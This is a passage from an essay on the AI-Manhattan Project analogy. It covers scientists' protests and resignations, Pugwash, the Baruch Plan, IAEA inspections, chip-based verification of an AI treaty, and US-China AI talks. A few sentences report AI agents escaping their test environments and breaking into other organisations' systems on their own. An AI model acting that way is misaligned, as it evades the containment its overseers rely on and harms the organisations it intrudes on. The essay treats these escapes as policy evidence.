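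Critics also used the film against Anthropic. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for every lawful purpose, and Trump ordered the government to phase it out over six months. Forever Wars' *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To* asked what Amodei had expected when he signed a contract with the Pentagon, and whether he had seen *Oppenheimer*. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, instead attacked him for restricting the government's use of AI. It imagines that a company called McBombalds owns the atomic bomb and lets the government use it only on certain conditions. Each bomb has a switch that disarms it over cities, and only the company can turn the switch off.

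The McBombalds story points to a real problem for a company that compares its product to the bomb, because few people would let a private firm decide how a country uses nuclear weapons. But Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so it is not a neutral judge. Someone who accepts the comparison could also conclude that neither companies nor governments should build such a system.

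### The Franck Report and Szilárd's petition

While there was still time to decide whether to use the bomb, scientists in Chicago objected. Their laboratory had finished most of its work by early 1945, and according to an Atlantic essay reposted by Portside, this left them free to think about what came next. They wanted to give Japan a chance to surrender before using the bomb, and to free science from official secrecy.

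In June, seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilárd, wrote a report for the secretary of war. They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control it. They proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. As Alta recounts, they also wanted to explore what kind of international control would be possible and how strict inspections might work. Franck took the report to Washington, but the secretary was away. A few days later, Oppenheimer's panel advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

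Szilárd then wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed it. Nautilus gives a range of 70 to 155, but the higher figure includes similar petitions at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee. Oppenheimer discouraged Edward Teller from circulating Szilárd's petition at Los Alamos. General Groves held it back until 1 August, when Truman was in Germany, and Truman never saw it.

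The scientists were less united than the petition suggests. In July the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its staff on how to use the bomb:

| Preferred course | Share |
|---|---|
| A military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender | 46% |
| A test in America with Japanese observers present | 26% |
| Whatever the military thought most effective | 15% |
| A public test, but no military use | 11% |
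| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in the war | 2% |

So even in Chicago, where opposition was strongest, 61 per cent accepted some military use in Japan from the start.

Alta compares the Franck Report with the open letter of spring 2023, in which more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. No large company paused. The signatories could make their case in public, whereas wartime secrecy prevented Franck and Szilárd from doing so.

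Letters from employees are a closer parallel. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without punishing them. AI employees wrote another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in 2026.

The most effective employees' letter in AI aimed to bring back a chief executive rather than to slow the company down. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days. Szilárd's petitioners couldn't make a similar threat, because their part of the work was largely over, the bombs were nearly ready, and the government could do without them. An AI company can't train its next model without its researchers,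 so they have more power than the Chicago scientists did.

### Rotblat and the people who resign

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos early in 1944. He recalled being shocked that March when Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its own bomb project, and he left on Christmas Eve. In the interview with Patel, Rhodes mistakenly dated his departure to May 1945, after the German surrender. The earlier date makes his decision more striking, because Germany was still fighting.

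But Rotblat's resignation had no visible effect on the project. Security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that much of their evidence was false, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard only that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He later wrote that many of the others stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while some thought it would save American lives and others feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, who led a division at Los Alamos, later said that it had not occurred to him to walk away when Germany surrendered.

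People who leave AI companies today usually say why, and NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists several who did. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, complained in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, who had worked on safety there, compared the company to the Titanic. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that the world was in peril. NDTV also lists Sutskever, but when he left OpenAI he said he was confident that it would build safe AI, and he soon founded another company to build superintelligence.

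Jacob Coxon received far more attention than any of them. He was a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 115 million views, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Fortune (2026) noted that earlier public resignations had mostly targeted OpenAI, and that this time two current Anthropic employees publicly backed some of what he said.

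Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, plausibly argued that this post spread when earlier ones had not because the attack on Hugging Face and an AI breakthrough in mathematics had already drawn more public attention to AI, and because "fear sells". Lambert thought Coxon had no idea what was about to happen.

Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with rivals, but he worried about where competition would lead. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in the interview, reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He also thought that people in AI were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and used that fear to justify going faster. This is close to Rotblat's reason for leaving the Manhattan Project, except that Rotblat knew Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb.

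Most worried employees stay, and they too have a precedent, though a less famous one, in Hans Bethe. He opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but joined the work on it after the Korean War began, partly in the hope of proving it impossible. At Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954, he said he still felt he had done the wrong thing. People at Anthropic often argue that the most careful developers should get to powerful AI first. Bethe's case shows that someone can join a dangerous project for decent reasons, help it succeed and be unable to say afterwards whether he made it any safer.

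### Pugwash

Rotblat had more influence after the war than when he resigned. In 1957 he helped bring 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. The meeting grew into a series of conferences, and he ran the organisation behind them until 1973. Participants met in private and spoke for themselves, so they could discuss ideas that their governments were not ready to propose. Historians credit these discussions with helping to prepare the 1963 test ban treaty and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

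It is hard to tell how much Pugwash achieved. Soviet participants needed their government's permission to attend, and the two governments had their own reasons to sign treaties. But the meetings probably helped some Soviet scientists persuade their leaders that missile defences would feed the arms race, an argument many officials had at first found absurd.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble the Pugwash conferences. They began in Britain in 2023 and bring together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At the 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants cited the cooperation between scientists and governments that had helped to avert nuclear war. Pugwash is a less dramatic example than Oppenheimer or Rotblat because it involved years of meetings rather than a single moment of conscience. But it may be the most useful example for people who have already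 helped to build AI, since they can't undo that work.

### Why the scientists had so little influence

Bismarck Analysis, a political consultancy, studied why scientists had so little influence on nuclear policy and what AI researchers could learn from it. It found that political skill and connections mattered more than scientific distinction. The history supports this. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who knew how Washington worked, helped turn atomic research into a huge national programme. Niels Bohr, one of the greatest physicists alive, met Churchill in 1944 to discuss the dangers of the bomb, and afterwards Churchill wanted the authorities to watch him.

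Common Dreams draws the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists "possess considerable influence and agency" and so have a great responsibility. Both claims can be true, because scientists' influence depends on timing and on what the government already wants. The MAUD report succeeded in showing the government how to get a weapon it wanted, but the Franck Report had no such success when it recommended holding back a weapon that was nearly finished. After the war, scientists helped persuade Congress to put civilians in charge of the atomic programme, but many politicians already distrusted military control.

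By this reasoning, AI researchers have the most influence before a company has finished a powerful system. That is also when they know the least about what the system will do, and when a warning is easiest to dismiss. Coxon drew a similar conclusion, telling AFP in November 2026 that AI safety was now a political problem rather than a technical one, and that only political action would slow the companies down.

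### The charge of self-promotion

An AI company that compares its product to the atomic bomb is also claiming to have built one of the most important inventions in history. Critics suspect that companies make the comparison for this reason. Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2023 that the linguist Emily Bender had accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from their real practices, such as taking data and wasting energy. That summer Roose wrote, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Notable quotes*, that Anthropic's obsession with safety had been good for its image and had given its executives more influence with regulators. The Serbian newspaper Kurir, following Newsweek, reported the critics' view that doomsday talk was a dark marketing trick, and noted that Anthropic's value had risen sixfold in a year when it was publicly calling for regulation of its own industry.

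Nolan made a subtler objection in a 2023 interview with WIRED. He said that if we accept that AI is all-powerful, we also accept that it can relieve people of responsibility for what they do with it. He thought the biggest danger was that we would attribute godlike qualities to AI and so "let ourselves off the hook". If a company's AI refuses someone a loan or picks the wrong target, the people who chose to build and use it are responsible. The same applies to a catastrophe, but describing AI as unstoppable makes the people building it sound as if they are only watching it happen.

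The comparison can also flatter people who have nothing to sell. Someone who adjusts training software for a living may prefer to think of the job as part of a turning point in history. Feeling important could make employees take their duties seriously and behave more responsibly. It could also make them less willing to leave, because few people want to give up work they consider historic.

The marketing theory doesn't easily explain the people who resign. Coxon quit two months before his first Anthropic shares were due to vest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth as a result, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Hinton gave up less, since he was 75 and already rich, but he had no product to advertise after he left Google.

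Alarm can also cost the companies money. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that, within days of Coxon's post, Altman advised against OpenAI selling shares to the public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. The sale might have raised $60 billion or more. Globes acknowledged that OpenAI might have planned the delay anyway. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November, and AFP put the company's value at about $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day. Common Dreams, which gives a higher valuation, estimated that Anthropic's founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion. If talk of extinction was meant to raise the share price, it may have worked, but investors may instead have bought the shares despite the warnings.

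### Telling sincerity from advantage

An executive risks little by warning the public about AI and may gain attention, so a warning is weak evidence of what he believes. Giving up money is much better evidence. Suppose one in 50 employees who sincerely fear AI would give up a fortune over it, but only one in 1,000 of those who don't. If the two groups are the same size, an employee who gives up a fortune is 20 times as likely to be sincere as not. Staying is almost no evidence either way, because 98 per cent of the sincere employees and 99.9 per cent of the others would stay. So critics can't infer from the wealth of Anthropic's staff that they are only pretending to fear AI.

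Promises are harder to judge. Nautilus reported that Drake Thomas, who works on risk at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving, but this was a hypothetical trade. Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would be a large sacrifice but also gives them a charitable reason to want the company to grow. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November he called them "blood money" but hesitated to part with them, explaining that he liked money. People on social media mocked him, and a few days later he pledged all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, though he had not yet named any.

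Statements people made in private, or before they had anything to gain, can also help test the marketing theory. The Information reports that Amodei wrote early memos at OpenAI on computers disconnected from the internet, for fear of hackers. This suggests he took the danger seriously when there were few customers to impress, although it shows concern about theft rather than extinction. Coxon claims that executives express more fear in private than to the press. If that is true, they are playing down the danger in public, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. Private messages that come out in lawsuits could test his claim.

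A share prospectus is another useful source, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. In *AI #192*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi thought it showed how the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. A warning about catastrophe in a prospectus would prove little, because lawyers include every risk they can imagine. It would be more revealing if the company told the public that AI might kill everyone but left this out of the prospectus.

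The most telling evidence is what companies do when caution is expensive, and that record is mixed. According to Kurir, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the Hugging Face attack and moved staff to other work at considerable cost. But in February, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train models above certain levels without adequate safeguards, and blamed competition. That doesn't prove its leaders were insincere, since they may believe that a careful company has to stay near the front. But anyone who reasons this way can keep building AI however dangerous they think it is, so their fears make little difference to what the company does.

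Sincerity is also no guarantee that a warning is right, as the refugee physicists' honest fear of a German bomb showed.

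## The Baruch Plan, the IAEA and whether nuclear control carries over to AI

Several of the people most closely involved with the bomb believed that no country could safely own it. They wanted international control, in which an international body owns, licenses or inspects a dangerous technology. Governments considered a radical version in 1946 but could not agree on it, and over the next 25 years they settled for something weaker. People who want a treaty on AI borrow from both the radical version and the weaker one.

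### From Bohr to Baruch

Niels Bohr joined the Allied bomb project late in 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb whatever the Americans did. In 1944 he urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project before they used the bomb, without explaining how to make one, so that the three countries could discuss controls while they were still allies. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but that September he and Churchill rejected the idea. Telling Stalin would have revealed little, because he already knew about the project from his spies, but it is much less certain that it would have made him willing to agree to anything.

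In January 1946 the United Nations (UN) created a commission on atomic energy, and the American government needed a proposal to put to it. Dean Acheson, a senior official at the State Department, asked a group of consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led the group, and Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. They started from the view that inspection would be difficult, because countries need the same uranium and much of the same equipment for power stations as for bombs. If each country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to guess what its government intended, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers as inspectors.

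The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published in March, therefore proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could have small research reactors under licence. Inspectors would not need to judge intentions, because any government they caught mining uranium or building an enrichment plant on its own would be breaking the rules. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. If one country seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have plants on theirs, and time to react before it could build many bombs.

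President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him "quite sick". On 14 June Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban first, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months, and controls afterwards. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but nobody could carry it out without Soviet consent.

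### Why the plan failed

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb project and let foreigners survey its territory while the United States still had bombs. If the agreement had then collapsed, the Americans would still have known how to build more, and the Soviets would have had to start again. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no reliable way to check that nobody else was making any. The Soviet leaders also expected to lose any vote they could not veto, because the United States had more allies at the UN.

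Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that rivals will also see an AI agreement as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. China could make this objection to any American proposal to freeze AI development while American models are ahead.

A fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb two weeks after Hiroshima, and Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, a few days before the UN commission voted on the Baruch Plan.

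In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI, studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI. They blame its failure on growing hostility between the superpowers, fears for national sovereignty, American domestic politics and too much secrecy. They think secrecy could do similar harm to AI policy by preventing officials from debating decisions properly and by making rivals suspicious. General Groves, for example, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and might need twenty years to build a bomb, and secrecy kept many people who could have corrected him out of the discussion.

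Zaidi and Dafoe also found that between 1944 and 1951, powerful people seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up the American nuclear monopoly. This gives AI campaigners some hope that a shock might briefly make governments willing to consider a treaty they would now dismiss. But as Hatz notes, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case with a possibly biased historical record. The willingness also ended before governments reached an agreement. Lilienthal's group had only about two months to write its report, which is a good argument for drafting AI treaties before anyone needs them.

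### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would share it out for peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they don't divert material to bombs, but it runs no mines or power stations. It therefore relies on the sort of inspection that Lilienthal's group had considered inadequate.

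The IAEA's inspectors work rather like auditors. A government declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They try to notice quickly if a "significant quantity" is missing, roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

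The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made such inspections compulsory for most of the world. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament. All other members promised never to build any, and received help with nuclear energy in return. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (Eoin McNamara, 2024) points out that governments took about 25 years from the first bombs to negotiate the treaty and bring it into force. Boudreaux and his colleagues think the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They do not expect a similar agreement on AI until the main powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

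In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because American and Soviet alliances also protected many countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb.

The IAEA has been better at detecting violations than at stopping them, and it has sometimes missed them. Until 1991 Iraq hid a large weapons programme from inspectors who regularly visited its declared sites. In 1992 inspectors worked out from samples that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. When the agency catches a country cheating, it can do little more than report the country to the Security Council, whose permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

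### An IAEA for AI, or a ban

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests. The agency could also set security standards and restrict the release of a system. Smaller projects would be exempt. The founders thought that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

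The idea has spread since then. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, held up the IAEA as an example when an interviewer asked whether he feared ending up like Oppenheimer. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has also made the comparison, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*.

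The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build bombs, whereas the agency OpenAI proposed would inspect companies that are trying to build superintelligence. That makes it more like a safety regulator for power stations. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be as deadly as a nuclear war is unlikely to be satisfied with inspecting the companies building it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a ban instead. In *Time* in March 2023, he proposed limiting the computing power anyone, including governments and armies, could use to train an AI, and enforcing the limit with air strikes. He wrote that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) explain their support for such measures in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone on Earth,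 whoever builds it, but they think people can still prevent this.

The proposed treaty would gather the most powerful chips in places that international monitors can watch. Nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision, which is a very low limit. The treaty would also ban publishing research on more efficient ways to build AI. This resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal Report more than the IAEA. An inspector who found an unregistered cluster of chips would not have to ask what its owner planned to do with it, just as Lilienthal's inspectors would not have had to ask why a country was mining uranium.

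Some proposals fall between the positions of OpenAI's founders and Yudkowsky, and adapt the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, would have member countries regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stay out. Hatz reports the criticism that a club of rich countries would decide what everyone else may have. Non-nuclear countries have made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades.

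### Chips and uranium

All these plans depend on controlling chips, because chips are the part of AI most like uranium. Girish Sastry and co-authors argued in 2024 that governments can control hardware more easily than data or algorithms, since chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. According to Horowitz and Kahn, Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

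But chips and nuclear material differ in ways that matter to an inspector:

| | Bomb material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| How to find it | It gives off radiation, and making it takes distinctive plants | They give off no radiation, but large data centres need a lot of power and cooling |
| How much is dangerous | A fixed amount, such as 8 kg of plutonium | An amount that falls as algorithms improve |
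| What happens to it in use | The explosion destroys it | The same chips can train one model after another |
| What it produces | One bomb | A file that anyone who has it can copy |

The hardest problem for a treaty is probably that the computing power needed to train a capable AI system keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a system that took 6,400 chips to train would take only 100 four years later. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still make about one bomb a hundred years from now, but a limit on chips would have to keep falling to stay as effective. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as hardware, although research is much harder to police.

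Horowitz and Kahn don't think chips can play the role that uranium plays in nuclear control. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls can delay the spread of a technology but not prevent it.

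Horowitz and Kahn are probably right about export controls that one group of countries imposes on another. But under the proposals for a global treaty, China would be a member and would help enforce the limits, so inspectors would also visit Chinese chip factories. Their objection then becomes a doubt about whether China and the United States would ever both sign.

### Whether inspectors could check an AI treaty

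In 2023, the AI policy researcher Mauricio Baker studied verification in three kinds of nuclear agreement to assess whether a treaty on AI could be verified. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems for AI could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors had handled successfully. His argument applies to AI systems whose developers need thousands of specialised chips. Hatz explains that Baker would have inspectors focus on hardware rather than the many aspects of AI that are hard to observe.

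One nuclear precedent shows how inspectors can check something without learning everything about it. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched medium-range missiles. The first stage of one banned Soviet missile looked much like that of a permitted missile, which the same factory was still making. American inspectors lived outside the factory gates and X-rayed containers as they came out. They saw enough to rule out the banned missile, but not the full design of the permitted one.

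Companies would want the same protection for their models. Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, described a possible method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, and the owner would have to show that the records on them came from permitted work. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned training run. An inspector who checks 300 chips at random has a chance of

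1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

of picking at least one that took part. So inspectors could catch most cheats by looking at 0.3 per cent of the chips, provided that the records are hard to fake.

This only works in data centres the inspectors know about. If a country kept 1,000 chips in an undeclared building, checking every chip elsewhere would not reveal them. Iraq deceived the IAEA in the same way. Baker therefore wanted governments to start early by developing checks that protect secrets and building an incomplete inspection system they could extend quickly once they had the political will. He makes a good case that inspection is possible, but the engineering he considered necessary has to come first, and smugglers will keep moving unrecorded chips in the meantime.

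### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of this. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the first meeting would take place by November. ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue.

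The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the nuclear policy researcher Christopher LaRoche gives a plausible reason for having one. If AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems by themselves, as OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. An investor in the same article points out that much depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

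When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The American treasury secretary announced the agreement on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

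People who want a treaty can reply that nuclear agreements also started small. The hotline came nine years before the first treaties limiting missiles and missile defences. But AI has improved so quickly that nine years may be far too long. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that countries should first learn to govern AI at home, which they think is both harder and more urgent. A government that has never inspected its own companies would have trouble assuring another country that those companies were complying with a treaty.

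The two countries could also cooperate without limiting what either builds. During the Cold War, American officials shared some of what they knew about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, now the head of RAND, who wanted to find an AI equivalent, a safety technology that each side would be glad for its rival to have. Jeffrey Ding studied how countries shared such nuclear technology and found that simple technology was easier to share. More complex safeguards required much more trust, because engineers had to work closely together and risked revealing secrets. AI safety methods may be closer to the complex kind, since explaining how to control a model could also reveal how to build one.

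### How AI differs from the bomb

Critics of the whole comparison usually begin with AI's many uses. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but the same AI system may help one person design a medicine and another make a nerve agent. Horowitz and Kahn add that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry. People would therefore lose much more from a strict limit on AI than from a strict limit on uranium.

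That is a good reason to expect more resistance to an AI treaty. But the line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is itself partly a convention. Lilienthal's group thought the two were so closely connected that countries could not be trusted with either. Enriching uranium to the 4 per cent or so that most power stations use takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade. Diplomats and inspectors drew the line by agreeing on what to allow and what to measure, and they might be able to draw one for AI, for example at a certain size of training run. That line would be cruder, because a large training run can produce a harmless system.

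Horowitz and Kahn also observe that even one old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while better AI brings gradual advantages. They concede that superintelligence might be an exception, but call it ambiguous and unproven. Much of the disagreement is about this exception. Yudkowsky and the founders of OpenAI proposed international control for superintelligence, while most of the critics' examples concern the AI that people use today. The critics are right that the nuclear model is excessive if superintelligence is impossible or a long way off. But if it is close, the wide usefulness of present-day AI is little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence would be.

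Companies, rather than governments, develop most AI. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls AI and the Manhattan Project "polar opposites" because the American government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. McNamara worries that experts who advise on AI safety are closer to commercial interests than the government scientists who shaped nuclear arms control were.

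This makes governing AI harder, but not impossible. In 1946 Congress made nuclear material government property, and it could regulate or take over AI companies too. Klyman and Piliero point to a milder precedent, the Outer Space Treaty, which holds countries responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give each government a strong reason to supervise its firms.

The most serious differences are that AI models are easy to copy and are released commercially. Klyman and Piliero explain that moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across a border takes a large operation that intelligence agencies can notice. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, and users can remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training. Even companies that keep their weights secret sell access to millions of people. The *Foreign Affairs* essay found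 nothing comparable in the history of nuclear weapons, since no government ever offered them to the public. Nuclear history therefore offers little guidance on controlling an AI model after its release. It is more relevant to controlling what developers may train, which is another reason so many proposals concentrate on chips.

Many writers think that AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima. After 1945, people knew what nuclear weapons did, while experts still dispute whether advanced AI would be catastrophic at all. Hatz found this point in work by Simon Chesterman, Akash Wasil and others, who contrast this disagreement with the unified response to the bombing. The *Foreign Affairs* essay makes a similar argument about the recent escapes of AI agents from their test environments. According to Minval Politika's summary, the escapes alarmed officials in Washington but did no large-scale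 harm and were too remote from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure.

The Baruch Plan failed within seventeen months of Hiroshima, while the memory of the bombing was still fresh. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers and China had tested a bomb. Governments agreed to it once each had a selfish reason to do so. A disaster may be necessary to make governments consider strict controls, but Hiroshima was far from enough to make them agree.

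Other critics think the comparison overstates how well nuclear control has worked. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze complains that people choose comparisons with comforting endings, and that the arms race reassures them because they remember it as something governments managed. *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (Rim Country Gazette, 2026) makes the same objection to Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley who wants an AI treaty with inspections like those in nuclear agreements. Recent events support this objection. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

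Tooze's point applies better to politicians who cite arms control as proof that a treaty would work than to the AI safety community, many of whose members describe nuclear history as a series of narrow escapes.

Those who reject the nuclear model usually want something more modest. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set common standards, such as the organisation that coordinates civil aviation. Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting behaviour instead of technology, and cite a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Countries could similarly give notice of large training runs.

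These ideas would be much easier to adopt, and they suit the dangers of faulty or misused products, but they offer less protection against a system that a government or company badly wants to build. Aviation standards work because every airline wants its planes to land safely, but no standards body has stopped a great power from acquiring a decisive weapon.

### Who decides, and who guards the weapons

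Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts part of the comparison and examines three aspects that she thinks others have neglected, including command. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the heads of AI companies can decide almost alone to release a system that might eventually harm millions of people. She reports that a former colleague of Altman's did not think he should "have his finger on the button". But voters choose a president, Congress can remove one, and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas company heads answer to investors. Gibbons concludes that goodwill is not enough and that every developer needs outside oversight.

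She is right about democratic legitimacy, but her safeguards may not help much in a nuclear crisis, when a president has only minutes to decide and Congress could not act in time. An AI company can take weeks to decide whether to release a model, and can withdraw it afterward if it has not published the weights. In that respect AI should be easier to put under shared control.

Gibbons's article in War on the Rocks also compares how the two technologies are protected. The American military uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, so that nobody steals one or fires one by accident. AI companies, by contrast, make money by getting their products to as many people as possible. Gibbons argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they deserve the same protection as nuclear weapons, though she doubts that this is achievable. She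 cites the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 to show that a model, unlike a warhead, may also escape on its own. For now she wants more secure test environments, and she thinks governments may need to delay the release of more capable models and restrict AI that improves itself.

The procedures for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure have also failed. In 2007 an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads across the country, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours that they were missing. If an organisation with decades of practice can lose track of six warheads, a young company will probably make worse mistakes with an AI model, which can be copied.

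Third, Gibbons thinks that treating AI as a new Manhattan Project is steering policy off course. She opens this discussion with Einstein's regret at signing the letter to Roosevelt. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which is hard to combine with a race.

### What Hatz's review shows

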